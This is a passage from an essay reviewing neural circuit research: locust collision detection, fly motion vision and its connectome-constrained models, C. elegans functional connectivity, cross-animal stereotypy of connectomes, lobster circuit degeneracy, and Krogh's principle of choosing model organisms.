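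The size term is loosely constrained too. Let the firing rate be θ' times any function h(θ). Since s/R equals cot(θ/2), the peak comes when

cot(θ/2) = −h'(θ)/h(θ)

This equation contains neither size nor speed, so it also yields a fixed angle. For example, θ'/(1 + 26θ³), with θ in radians, peaks at 24° for every approach. Gabbiani and colleagues proved in 1999 that their formula is the only one that works, up to a final transformation of the output, but the proof assumes that neurons with different thresholds share the same formula and differ only in α. If each neuron can have its own formula, other formulas are possible.

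*Dendritic Pooling of Noisy Threshold Processes Can Explain Many Properties* (Keil, 2015) builds on an earlier model that scaled inhibition by a power law. Keil assumes that each input channel is noisy and stays silent below a threshold. Noise pushes weak inputs over the threshold occasionally and stronger inputs more often, so the average output of many channels rises smoothly with input strength, approximating a power law. The model reproduces many of the LGMD's responses, but only with suitable noise in the inhibitory pathway.

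Other explanations focus on the network that feeds the LGMD. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* (2010) argues that the response comes from these layers of cells. *Two identified looming detectors in the locust* (2016) describes how the excitatory terminals face each other in pairs, each able to inhibit its neighbour and itself. In a simulation, this self-inhibition helped the LGMD respond more to approaching objects than to passing ones. Zhu, Dewell and colleagues (2018), in *Pre-synaptic Muscarinic Excitation Enhances the Discrimination of Looming Stimuli*, agree that the input network sharpens the response, but find that the acetylcholine receptors that the 2016 paper treats as inhibitory instead mediate excitation between the inputs.

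The picrotoxin and background experiments are the best evidence against the claim that the network does all the computation, because they show that inhibition onto the LGMD itself controls its firing late in the approach. The network could still make an important contribution earlier on. The experiments also don't favour a logarithm and an exponential over Keil's power law, because both accounts need inhibition that grows with size.

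The cell's tolerance of different images is a stricter test for any model. Its threshold angle stays the same for squares, discs, checkerboards and concentric squares, and for most directions of approach in the horizontal plane. A simple simulation by the 2004 group, which added up excitation and inhibition in a cell without dendrites, got the timing right for black squares approaching at right angles to the eye but failed for textured objects and other directions.

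Even if the logarithmic scheme is right for the LGMD, neurons may not generally multiply this way. *Scaling Our World View* (2018) points out that many touch-sensitive neurons fire in proportion to the stimulus, not to its logarithm. A network that relied on logarithms would also need an extra exponential step to add the original quantities.

### What the neuron does for the locust

The DCMD connects to the jumping and flight circuits, which suggests that it warns of collisions, but early recordings from behaving locusts showed no clear link between its firing and escape. About 20 other neurons in the lobula also respond to approaching objects, so the locust may not rely on the LGMD alone.

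Later recordings showed a closer relationship between the DCMD's firing and the jump. Before it jumps, a locust tenses the opposing muscles of its hind legs together for about 100 milliseconds, and it takes off when one set relaxes. According to *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* (2012), the locust prepares to jump as the DCMD's firing rises, tenses both sets of muscles around the peak, and takes off when the firing has dropped below 10% of its peak. A single burst of excitation can't trigger the whole jump, because take-off requires the excitation to stop. The fall in firing after the threshold angle, which the size term produces, may therefore be as useful as the rise. In *Multiplexing of Motor Information in the Discharge of a Collision Detecting Neuron*, Fotowat, Harrison and Gabbiani (2011) extended such recordings to freely moving locusts, using telemetry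 to record the DCMD and motor neurons together.

A threshold angle gives less warning of faster objects. An object 12 cm wide approaching at 2 metres per second fills 24° of the view 141 milliseconds before impact, but at 10 metres per second it does so only 28 milliseconds before. With a delay of 27 milliseconds, the LGMD's firing would then peak almost at the moment of collision. Flying locusts seem to act on smaller images, since earlier studies linked their avoidance manoeuvres to an angle of about 10°. The objects in those studies came from the front, where the locust's vision is sharper.

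Interventions give stronger evidence than correlations. *Burst Firing in a Motion-Sensitive Neural Pathway Correlates with Expansion Properties*, a 2016 commentary, cites an experiment in which adding spikes to the DCMD made a locust's wings move asymmetrically, as they do in steering. In *Biophysics of object segmentation in a collision-detecting neuron* (2018), Dewell and Gabbiani blocked HCN channels, which open when the voltage falls. This left the LGMD unable to distinguish a solid approaching object from a scattered one and impaired the locusts' escape behaviour.

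That experiment links escape to processing in the dendrites, but it disrupted the cell's sensitivity to pattern, not the product of speed and size. The formula allows a more specific test. Weakening the inhibition enough to reduce α from 4.7 to 3 should raise the threshold angle from 24° to 37°. For an object with *R* = 30 milliseconds, the firing would peak about 50 milliseconds later. If the locust times its jump by this signal, the jump should be late by a similar amount.

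## Was the understanding built from the circuit up, or did theory come first?

Researchers first measured the direction tuning of the fly's T4 and T5 cells in 2013, 57 years after Hassenstein and Reichardt wrote down the algorithm that those cells help carry out. Researchers found delay lines in the barn owl about 40 years after Jeffress proposed them. In the electric fish and the locust, they worked out the algorithm and identified the cells at about the same time.

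| System | Algorithm proposed | Evidence behind the proposal | Cells matched to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly motion vision | 1956 | How a tethered beetle turned | T4 and T5 in 2013; T4's way of multiplying in 2022 |
| Mammalian retina | 1965 | Spikes from the rabbit's ganglion cells | Starburst branches in 2002; their connections in 2011 |
| Barn owl hearing | 1948 | None from the owl; the circuit was hypothetical | Delay lines in the late 1980s |
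| Fly compass | 1990s, for rodents | Head direction cells | E-PG neurons in 2015; P-EN neurons in 2017 |
| Electric fish | By 1978 | How fish shifted their frequency in artificial fields | Midbrain cells by 1985; a second motor pathway in 1993 |
| Locust collision detection | 1995 | Firing of the LGMD itself | The LGMD came first; a source of its inhibition in 2018 |

"Theory" means several things in these histories. Jeffress imagined a circuit. Hassenstein and Reichardt inferred mechanisms from behaviour, as Heiligenberg's group later did with the fish. Barlow and Levick, and the researchers who studied the LGMD, inferred mechanisms from the spikes of neurons inside the circuit they wanted to explain.

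### The case for theory

An electron microscope image of a T4 dendrite shows synapses from several cell types, sorted into three zones, but it doesn't show which zone, if any, supplies a delayed signal. Researchers could interpret the zones because they already knew that a motion detector has to compare neighbouring points at different times. They also had a reason to ask where the circuit subtracts signals for opposite directions of motion, which led them to the LPi cells.

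The same is true of the owl's delay lines. An axon that takes a long route to its target looks unremarkable unless someone has suggested that the length matters.

Some of these theories also worked in animals other than the ones that inspired them. Hassenstein and Reichardt based their detector on a beetle, but it also predicted how flies turn. Theorists devised ring attractors for rodents, whose brains are very different from a fly's. When two groups examined the fly's P-EN neurons in 2017, both recognised the sideways shift in their connections as a way to move the bump of activity in a ring attractor. Marr's scheme would lead us to expect this, because it describes an algorithm separately from the parts that run it.

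The argument's weakness is that we can't know how the research would have gone without the theories. Seelig and Jayaraman filmed a patch of activity that circled the ellipsoid body as the fly turned, and someone who had never heard of ring attractors could have guessed that the patch represents heading. Theory was more useful for the next question of how the patch stays in place in the dark.

### What the circuits added

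A theory can also mislead people. Textbooks applied Jeffress's model to mammals for decades, but it gave no reason to expect the long best delays that physiologists found in guinea pigs in 2001.

In the fly, circuit data changed the proposed algorithm for motion detection. Recordings in 2016 showed that a single T4 or T5 cell combines Hassenstein and Reichardt's scheme with Barlow and Levick's. Surprisingly, T4's delayed input comes from Mi9, an inhibitory cell that enhances the response by falling silent, whereas an engineer building the 1956 detector would naturally make that input excitatory.

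Wiring data also revealed what recordings of activity could not. In the fly's compass, P-EG neurons turned out to contact a different cell type from the one some modellers had assumed, even though simulations with the wrong connection had worked. In the mouse retina, only wiring data could show whether starburst cells' connections to a ganglion cell depend on where their cell bodies lie or which way their branches point.

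Most of the candidate algorithms came from theory, and researchers used circuit data to choose between them, correct them and sometimes combine them. In all six cases, researchers already knew something about what the circuit did, from the animal's behaviour or its neurons' responses, before they used its wiring to explain how it worked.

### A worm with a wiring diagram

Biologists have tried working from the circuit up with the roundworm *C. elegans*. In 1986 they published a nearly complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), the diagram had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, and earlier attempts to fill it assumed without justification that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the others. The worm is otherwise an ideal subject, because its neurons and most of their connections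 are the same from one animal to the next.

The worm's wiring diagram has helped biologists work out particular circuits that link sensation to movement. It hasn't produced a general account of how the nervous system works, and in 2017 Krakauer and colleagues used it as their example of what wiring can't explain without a careful study of behaviour.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found another reason for the difficulty. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light, activated single neurons one at a time with light pulses, and recorded calcium signals from the other neurons in the head. In 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs met their strict standard for a functional connection, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the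 activity of the other.

To compare this map with what the anatomy predicts, they simulated the network and activated each simulated neuron in turn. They took the strengths of the connections from the wiring diagram and their signs from gene expression. Counting the synapses between two cells wouldn't have been enough, because a signal can reach a neuron by many routes.

Pairs of neurons with large simulated responses tended to have larger measured ones, and directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other. But many directly connected pairs showed no functional connection, and some pairs that should hardly have interacted responded strongly. In predicting the size of the responses across all pairs, the simulation did worse than guessing the average response every time (R² was below 0). Agreement improved when the researchers adjusted the connection strengths and signs to fit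 their own measurements, but it remained poor.

Part of the trouble is that neurons also communicate outside synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they may not be wired to. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. A neuropeptide can even reverse the apparent sign of a connection. The sensory neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but a neuropeptide makes it excite AIY instead.

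The experiment was limited by its use of immobilised worms from an engineered strain that was less active than ordinary worms. Responses also varied between trials and between animals, and for many pairs of neurons the data did not establish either a connection or its absence. Even so, the measured map predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did.

The worm is therefore a poor test of whether data are enough without theory, because the data were incomplete. A better theory of behaviour would not have shown which neuropeptides travel where. The new map records which neurons affect which others, but researchers still have to work out what the network computes.

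### A chip with nothing missing

Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study separates the two problems. A transistor's output, unlike a neuron's, follows predictably from its inputs, so the chip's wiring was enough to build an exact simulation. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

Jonas and Kording stress that wiring diagrams are useful, since the simulation would have been impossible without one. But they argue that even a perfect simulation isn't an explanation. They could break any transistor, and found that 1,565 of the 3,510 made no difference to any of the three games, but this didn't reveal the processor's basic cycle.

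They also propose a demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is to describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough to replace the part with a synthetic one. Groschner and colleagues came close for the T4 cell when they reproduced its voltage from recordings of its inputs.

Jonas and Kording raise some objections to the comparison themselves. They say that brains are noisy and contain redundancy that a chip lacks, and that a mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip, which is closer to *C. elegans* in scale and specialisation.

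A more serious objection is that a processor is a general-purpose machine. The game it plays depends on a program stored outside it, so no analysis of its wiring could find *Donkey Kong*. The fly's motion circuit has no separate program, and much of what it computes follows from how its cells connect and respond. The right counterpart to a T4 cell is the chip's adder, which the lesion experiments might have found if the chip had performed only one kind of operation at a time.

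This objection weakens the study as a prediction about small animal circuits. It doesn't show that large data sets are enough to explain a system, because finding the adder still depends on someone thinking to isolate addition. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* attributes the same problem in neuroscience to a shortage of mechanistic theory. Neuroscientists have good models of particular phenomena, such as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the spike, but keep discovering effects without a general account of how they arise.

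### Supplying the wiring and the task

Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues tried a compromise in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built an artificial network with the fly's wiring and trained it to solve a problem without specifying the algorithm.

The network has 45,669 model neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 columns. Nobody had a complete map of the fly's visual system when they built it, so they combined several partial maps and assumed that every column has the same wiring. Each neuron's voltage *V* follows the equation

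τ · dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest + Σ_j α · σ · N · f(V_j)

The sum runs over the neurons *j* that connect to neuron *i*, and photoreceptors also receive an input from the image. *N* is the number of synapses between the two cells, taken from electron microscope images. σ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and is inferred mostly from gene expression. The function *f* leaves positive voltages unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

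The images don't show the time constant τ, the resting voltage V_rest or α, the strength of one synapse. The researchers assumed that all cells of a type share the same τ and V_rest, and that α is the same for every connection between two given types. This left 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths, or 734 unknowns. One large cell type counts twice because its branches in two regions act separately. A similar network with the same cell types but no wiring data would have more than 3 million unknowns.

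They set these numbers by training the network to estimate the direction and speed of motion at every point in the image, at each moment, in 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film. A second, smaller network converted the model fly cells' activity into these estimates. Its input was only the activity at a single moment, so it couldn't detect motion by comparing frames, and the model cells had to do that.

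The team trained 50 copies of the network without using any recordings, then compared their responses with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction across the copies was correct for all 32 cell types known to prefer either brightening or darkening. In the models, T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, while the cells that feed them showed no preference for direction.

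The models also made errors. In the best ones, Tm4, an input to T5, responded to brightening instead of darkening, and in many models T5 responded to bright edges as well as dark ones.

### How much came from the task?

Lappalainen and colleagues first described their result as a prediction made with "only measurements of the connectivity". In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a referee called this incorrect because the network had also learned from a known task. The researchers changed the sentence to refer to "a specified neural computation". They also tested how much each ingredient contributed by removing it.

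| What they wanted to predict | What the network needed |
|---|---|
| Whether a cell prefers brightening or darkening | Which cell types connect, and the sign of each connection |
| Whether T4 and T5 distinguish directions | Training on motion, and which individual cells connect |
| Which direction each T4 or T5 subtype prefers | Training on motion, individual connections, synapse counts and signs |

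The result in the first row depends very little on the task. A network with the fly's wiring and random values for the unknown numbers got the preferences right. This makes sense because brightening changes the photoreceptors' voltage in a fixed direction, and the signs of the connections determine whether that change keeps its direction or reverses as it passes from cell to cell.

Direction is different, because it depends on timing, and the wiring doesn't contain the time constants. The training task also mattered. At a referee's request, the team trained the same network to reproduce its own input, which doesn't require comparing one moment with another. The retrained network predicted the cells' tuning no better than random values did.

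Being good at the task was not enough either. An ordinary artificial network with more than 414,000 parameters and no fly wiring estimated motion much more accurately, but its units don't correspond to any cells in the fly. The predictions also depended on distinguishing cell types. Treating the four T4 subtypes as one type and the four T5 subtypes as another did not make them worse, but reducing all the types to excitatory, inhibitory and mixed made them as poor as random predictions.

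Even together, the wiring and the task don't determine the answer, since the 50 models fell into three groups for the T4 subtype that prefers upward motion.

| Behaviour of the T4 subtype in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The correct group of models did best, but its error was only 0.4% lower than that of the group that reversed T4's preferred direction. The two groups differed in Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit opposite ends of the T4 dendrite. In the fly, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark. Models that swapped these preferences also reversed T4's preferred direction. A single recording from T4, Mi4 or Mi9 would rule out the wrong group.

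The referee saw this as a potentially serious limitation, because such recordings may be hard to obtain in less familiar circuits. The researchers replied that narrowing the possibilities to a handful is already a large gain, and that across the 50 models, those with lower task error tended to have more realistic tuning (r = 0.60). Both points are fair, but when the team analysed how the model T4 cells compute direction, it kept only models whose tuning matched recordings, so that part of the account depended on experiments.

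The task came from theory. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection because decades of research had shown that this part of the fly's brain detects motion. In Marr's terms, they supplied the problem and part of the implementation, and the algorithm came from training. They did not build in Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector or Barlow and Levick's.

The form of the equation also limited which algorithms training could find. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, so inhibition can subtract from excitation but can't divide it. The real T4 cell relies on division when Mi9's inhibition makes its membrane leaky. Silencing Mi9 in the model had no effect on T4, which matched an earlier silencing experiment in real flies. But the model lacked the mechanism that Groschner and colleagues found by measuring the cell's membrane resistance.

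### Would it work elsewhere?

The fly's visual system is repetitive, and biologists have studied its cell types for decades. To find out when the method might work for other circuits, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits and used them as stand-ins for brains. For each one, they gave a second network the same connections but not their strengths, trained it on the same digits, and compared the activity of matching units.

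When each network had only 10% of its possible connections, the median correlation was 0.85. With 80%, it was 0.38. Sparse wiring leaves fewer strengths to guess and probably fewer ways to do the task. When the second network also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. Another referee found this unsurprising, since the training had rewarded the network for staying close to those estimates. The same referee doubted that comparing individual units in dense networks means much, because their connections don't distinguish one unit from another. Most real circuits are sparse, so the 0.85 correlation is more relevant to them, but it comes from simple networks without loops.

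Some researchers have since tried to infer more from wiring without training a model on a task. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) examined the connections of six fly cell types, three Dm3 and three TmY, and predicted that they help the fly to see form. Their wiring suggests that each type responds to edges of a particular orientation. Seung inferred function almost directly from the wiring diagram, but he had to know already how an orientation detector might be wired, and his predictions still needed testing with recordings.

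*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) analyses the whole fly brain and finds that its activity is best described by small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another. Similar analyses of the worm and the fly have "rediscovered" known circuits, which is encouraging, but known circuits are easy to recognise. For an unfamiliar group of neurons, the method doesn't reveal what the group computes, and experiments that stimulate neurons are needed to test whether it behaves as predicted.

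Work on the worm now combines wiring with measured activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates neurons that control forward and backward crawling. The researchers stimulated each model neuron in turn to produce a map for comparison with the one Randi and colleagues had measured. Without stimulation, the forward neurons settled at higher activity than the reversal neurons, a bias towards crawling forwards that other researchers had also found.

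## Does it matter that the same neuron can be found in every animal?

Randi and colleagues mapped functional connections in *C. elegans* by pooling results from 113 worms, which worked only because a neuron such as AFD has a recognisable counterpart in every worm. Researchers also combined data from different flies to explain the T4 cell. They located its synapses in electron microscope images of dead flies, recorded its voltage in living ones, and measured its effect on steering in flies with altered genes. If they could not recognise a T4 cell from one fly to the next, each team would have had to make all its measurements on the same animal, as Briggman and colleagues did when they filmed activity in a piece of mouse retina and then sliced the same piece for electron microscopy.

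Recognisable cells also let researchers test in one animal what they predicted from another. This is unusually easy in the fruit fly because biologists have bred driver lines, strains that make a chosen protein in only one or a few cell types. A researcher who suspects from the wiring that a certain cell inhibits T4 can breed flies with that cell type silenced. Borst, Drews and Meier (2020), in *The neural network behind the eyes of a fly*, credit driver lines and activity-reporting proteins with revealing how the optic lobe's cells respond to light, long after anatomists had drawn their shapes. They also point out that horse flies, hover flies, blowflies and other groups have similarly shaped optic lobe neurons after 200 to 300 million years of separate evolution. Physiologists who had studied the large tangential cells of blowflies could therefore look for counterparts in *Drosophila*,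 and they found them.

### One cell or thousands of copies

The locust's LGMD is an identified neuron in the strict sense. Fifteen recordings from it are all of the same cell, so any differences between them come from differences between animals, between the left and right sides of the brain, or in the measurements.

T4 is a cell type, with one cell of each subtype for every point in an eye's view, or about 3,000 cells per eye in a fruit fly. An experimenter can average over many copies in one fly, and losing a single copy should hardly matter. Finding out what T4 does means silencing thousands of cells at once, which is possible with a driver line but not with an electrode.

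Researchers who group neurons by type may mistake two types for one. In the retina they can check for this, because cells of one type are regularly spaced and cover the surface with little overlap, an arrangement called a mosaic. A mixture of types disrupts the regular spacing. Helmstaedter, Briggman and colleagues (2013), in *Connectomic reconstruction of the inner plexiform layer in the mouse retina*, applied this check to the type 5 bipolar cells, which were too numerous to be a single type. They sorted the cells by which of two ganglion cell types they touched more. The 22 that had more contact with one of these formed a nearly complete mosaic, so they are probably a single type. Another 37 overlapped heavily and are probably a mixture.

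In the same reconstruction, the area of contact between individual cells varied widely, even when their types were strongly connected. But each On starburst cell devoted about a tenth of its contact area to that group of 37 as a whole, and this total varied by only about 16% from one starburst cell to the next. A starburst cell seems to follow a rule that sets how much contact it makes with a type of cell, but not which individual cells it touches. These figures come from one small patch of one retina, so they don't show how much mice differ from each other.

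### How alike are two flies?

Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared FlyWire, a connectome of one female fly's whole brain, with the hemibrain, which covers about half of another female's brain, giving them three hemispheres from two animals. FlyWire has more than 32,000 neurons that lie wholly within the central brain, and their numbers on the left and right sides differed by only 27.

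In the table, a connection means all the synapses from one cell type to another.

| Measure | Two sides of one brain | Two different brains |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types that differ in number of cells | About 1 in 6 | About 1 in 3 |
| Average difference in cells per type | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Connections found again in the other hemisphere or brain | 59–61% | 53% |
| Correlation between connection strengths | 0.97 | 0.80 |
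| Where one side has 30 synapses, the weakest quarter of matches has | 21 or fewer | Fewer than 13 |

Most of the missing connections behind the 53% figure are weak. A connection of more than ten synapses in one hemisphere was also present in each of the others over 90% of the time. Only 16% of connections were that strong, but they contained about 79% of all synapses. Connection strengths are less consistent, and part of their variation comes from the method. Schlegel and colleagues estimated that about 65% of the left–right differences in strength were no larger than imperfect reconstruction would produce.

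Two fly brains are almost as alike as the two sides of one brain. *Information flow, cell types and stereotypy in a full olfactory connectome* likewise found that the connections of neurons with the same shape vary about as much within a brain as between two brains. Pooling data across flies therefore adds little variation to that already found within one fly, at least in the brain regions these studies compared.

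However, the comparison favours cells that are easy to match. Schlegel and colleagues couldn't find 32% of the hemibrain's proposed cell types in FlyWire, and their figures for connections cover only the types they could match. They responded by redefining a cell type as a group of neurons that each have their closest matches in another brain, not their own. The definition is sensible, but it guarantees some repeatability because a group that doesn't recur no longer counts as a type.

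A third brain, from a male fly, provided a fairer test. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, a preprint, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) matched 96.4% of its neurons, and 98.8% of those in its optic lobe, to cell types in the female brains. They had to revise the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. They classed 7,205 cell types as having the same form in both sexes, 114 as differing between the sexes, and 331 as occurring in only one.

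### An irregular cell in a regular eye

The fly's optic lobe looks like the best case for repeatability, since the same column recurs some 800 times. The wiring into it is also extremely precise: *Imprecision in Vision* (Wernet and Silies, 2026) cites a finding of one misdirected axon in about 2,500 photoreceptors. Even there, only about 15 of the 40 main cell types that receive signals from the lamina appear once in virtually every column, by the paper's count. These include nearly all the main input cells of the motion pathways. The function of most of the other types is unknown.

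Motion-detecting cells may be regular because of what they compute. Wernet and Silies suggest that detecting motion requires comparing neighbouring points, and so needs a cell at every point. These cells may be well understood because biologists have studied motion vision since the 1950s, rather than because the cells are regular.

A cell type that recurs regularly can still have irregular wiring. Tm9, one of the main inputs to the T5 motion detectors, occurs once per column, has a distinctive shape and expresses its own marker genes. In *Heterogeneity of synaptic connectivity in the fly visual system*, Cornean, Molina-Obando and colleagues (2024) traced the inputs of 320 Tm9 cells in both optic lobes of one fly. Twenty cell types contacted Tm9 in at least 5% of columns, but only three did so in every column. Those three supplied about half of Tm9's input synapses. The rest came from a different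 mixture of partners in each column, with no visible pattern across the eye.

Some partners may appear to be missing only because the researchers ignored those that made fewer than three synapses. But when Cornean and colleagues activated two of the irregular inputs with light, Tm9 responded, though less than to its strongest regular input. They also labelled synapses genetically in other flies and found irregular wiring there too. Tm9 had four input types that were present in more than half the columns, while Tm1 and Tm2, which also feed T5, had 12 and 14.

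Tm9's receptive field size and response timing also vary more from column to column than those of Tm1 and Tm2. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* treated every column as identical, which now looks like a useful approximation. It is probably harmless for behaviours that add up motion across hundreds of columns, but the variation might matter more for a response that depends on a few columns, such as noticing a small object.

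### Twenty million model circuits

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls a crab's or lobster's foregut. Researchers can recognise the same neurons in each animal and know which ones connect. Part of the ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, which in the lobster repeats about every 1.5 seconds. A pacemaker group of three neurons, one AB and two PD, fires a burst that inhibits the other cells. When the inhibition ends, those cells rebound and fire bursts, first the LP neuron and then the five to eight PY neurons.

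Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the parts must be set for this rhythm to appear. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons, one each for the pacemaker group, LP and the PY cells. For each neuron they chose five or six versions with different sets of ion channels, which gave 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations. They linked the neurons with seven synapses, four with five possible strengths and three with six, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage fixed. This gave 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses. They simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

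About 20% of the 20 million model circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers took recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A model circuit passed if all 15 fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Of the 20 million, 452,516 passed (2.2%).

The successful circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Prinz and colleagues then picked three successful circuits and collected all those that came within 10% of each on every feature. These groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and even within them most of the synapses varied over the full range.

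Biologists call it degeneracy when different arrangements of parts produce the same function. The simulation shows that degenerate solutions exist in a simplified model, but not how many of them real lobsters use. The researchers chose the range of strengths themselves and left out two types of neuron. They also tested the circuits in only one chemical state, although modulators make the real ganglion produce many patterns. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the models to work under modulation might rule out many of them. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built.

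Experiments support at least the general idea. Earlier measurements had shown that the density of particular ion channels in the same identified neuron can differ severalfold between animals. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, then tested how synapses and the neurons' own properties combine to produce a target pattern. As the title indicates, synapses can make up for differences in how excitable the neurons are.

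### What an average can hide

If animals reach the same result with different settings, averaging their measurements can describe a circuit that no animal has. For example, the six-neuron model of the fly's compass works only at three exact connection strengths. If one fly had a strength of 12 and another had 4, both compasses would work, but a model with the average strength of 8 would slide into preferred positions. Nobody has shown that flies differ in this way. The example only shows why a working circuit's settings have to fit one another, which a researcher can discover only by measuring several of them in the same animal. Prinz and colleagues object more broadly that averaging treats differences between animals as experimental noise.

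Groschner and colleagues simulated a T4 cell using voltages recorded in many flies, so differences between flies could have made the simulation inaccurate. It still reproduced the real cell's responses, which suggests that flies don't differ much in the properties that affect those responses. But fitting a gain and threshold for each input could have compensated for some of the differences.

Averaging across animals can also make silencing experiments misleading. In some of the successful pyloric circuits, one synapse had zero strength, so removing it would change nothing. In others, the same synapse was strong, and removing it might stop the rhythm. An experimenter who averaged results from one animal of each kind would report a moderate effect that occurred in neither.

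The lobster work therefore limits how precisely a circuit's mechanism can be described for a whole species. An exact list of conductances describes one animal at most, but the account of the pyloric rhythm as a series of rebounds from inhibition can hold for all of them. Some tendencies in the synapses also recur. In successful model circuits, as in real lobsters, the pacemaker usually inhibits LP mainly through a fast synapse and PY mainly through a slow one, so LP can recover first.

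### How much repeatability does an explanation need?

Having the same neurons in every animal is not enough to explain how a nervous system works. The worm's neurons are the most consistent from animal to animal, yet most of its nervous system remains unexplained. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* lists 732 cell types in the male fly's optic lobe, many of which still have no known function. Helmstaedter and colleagues wrote in 2013 that researchers had plausibly explained only a few of the retina's computations, including direction selectivity, although most of its bipolar cells fitted known types.

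A uniquely identifiable neuron isn't necessary either. Researchers haven't had to find the same individual cell in two barn owls or two electric fish, because a cell's position, inputs and responses were enough to show its role. But all six explanations depended on some recurring unit, whether a single cell, a cell type, a layer or a map. Without one, it is hard to see how a researcher could repeat a measurement, let alone test a prediction in another animal.

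The fly's mushroom body, which stores memories of odours, is repeated only loosely from one animal to the next. Its main neurons, the Kenyon cells, receive largely random combinations of inputs from the cells that carry odour signals. Their number also varies between flies. Schlegel and colleagues counted 2,597 and 2,580 on the two sides of the FlyWire brain but 1,917 in the hemibrain. Most of the extra cells belonged to one type, and each cell of that type sampled about six odour channels in FlyWire, compared with nine in the hemibrain.

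Theorists had already calculated how many channels a Kenyon cell should sample to make odours easiest to tell apart. When Schlegel and colleagues repeated the calculation with the cell counts from each brain, the best number was lower in the brain with more cells, which matched what they had observed. This explanation doesn't depend on specific cells having specific partners. But the researchers did have to recognise Kenyon cells in both flies to count them and compare their inputs.

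## Does it matter that the task is narrow and the stimulus under control?

Identifying the same cells in every animal is of little use unless a researcher can also trigger their function on demand. An owl turns its head towards a sound, a fly turns with a moving scene, and an electric fish shifts the frequency of its electric signal when a neighbour's signal interferes with it. Each response is easy to evoke and measure.

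Biologists chose some of these animals for that reason. In a 1929 lecture, the Danish physiologist August Krogh said that for many problems there is "some animal of choice" in which to study them most conveniently. Biologists now call this Krogh's principle. Green, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *'Extreme' organisms and the problem of generalization*, illustrate it with a tortoise. Krogh's mentor, Christian Bohr, could measure gas exchange in each of its lungs separately because its windpipe divides unusually high in the neck. Experiments on tortoises and frogs later helped August and Marie Krogh show that gases cross the lung by diffusion alone.

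Hodgkin and Huxley worked out their equations for the spike by studying the squid's giant axon. This axon is about 1 mm across, wide enough to hold more than one electrode, while mammalian axons are less than a tenth as wide, according to *Model organisms and systems in neuroethology* (Wagner, Egelhaaf and Carr, 2024).

Electric fish still show jamming avoidance while researchers record from their neurons, and they offered Heiligenberg's group other conveniences:

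- A computer can imitate the signals that reach the fish, including the complicated mixture that several neighbours produce together.
- An experimenter can stimulate the receptors in the skin one at a time.
- The whole brain fits on a few microscope slides, yet it has layered regions that resemble cortex.

The owl is exceptionally good at locating sounds, and its brain is convenient to study because its hearing centres are larger and more orderly than those of a pigeon or chicken. The housefly, by contrast, is not a specialist in detecting motion. Werner Reichardt admired its flying, but he chose it largely because it is available all year, breeds easily and flies reliably in the laboratory. Physiologists later preferred the larger blowfly for recordings, and genetic tools then made the fruit fly the standard animal.

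### Inputs that an experimenter can exhaust

Suppose a researcher plays sounds to an owl through earphones, varying only the differences in timing and loudness between its ears. Time differences from −145 to +145 microseconds, in steps of 10, give 30 values. Combining them with 20 loudness differences gives 600 sounds, and playing each one for a second, ten times, takes 100 minutes. These sounds cover almost all the cues the owl could use to locate a sound of that kind.

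Nobody could test every possible picture. Olshausen points out in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* that a patch of only 8 by 8 pixels, each with 64 possible shades of grey, has 2³⁸⁴ versions, more than 10¹⁰⁰.

A narrow task also has a known right answer. The owl's head should point at the loudspeaker, so an experimenter can measure any error in degrees. If damage to a group of cells makes the owl miss to the left, the direction and size of the miss are clues to what those cells contribute.

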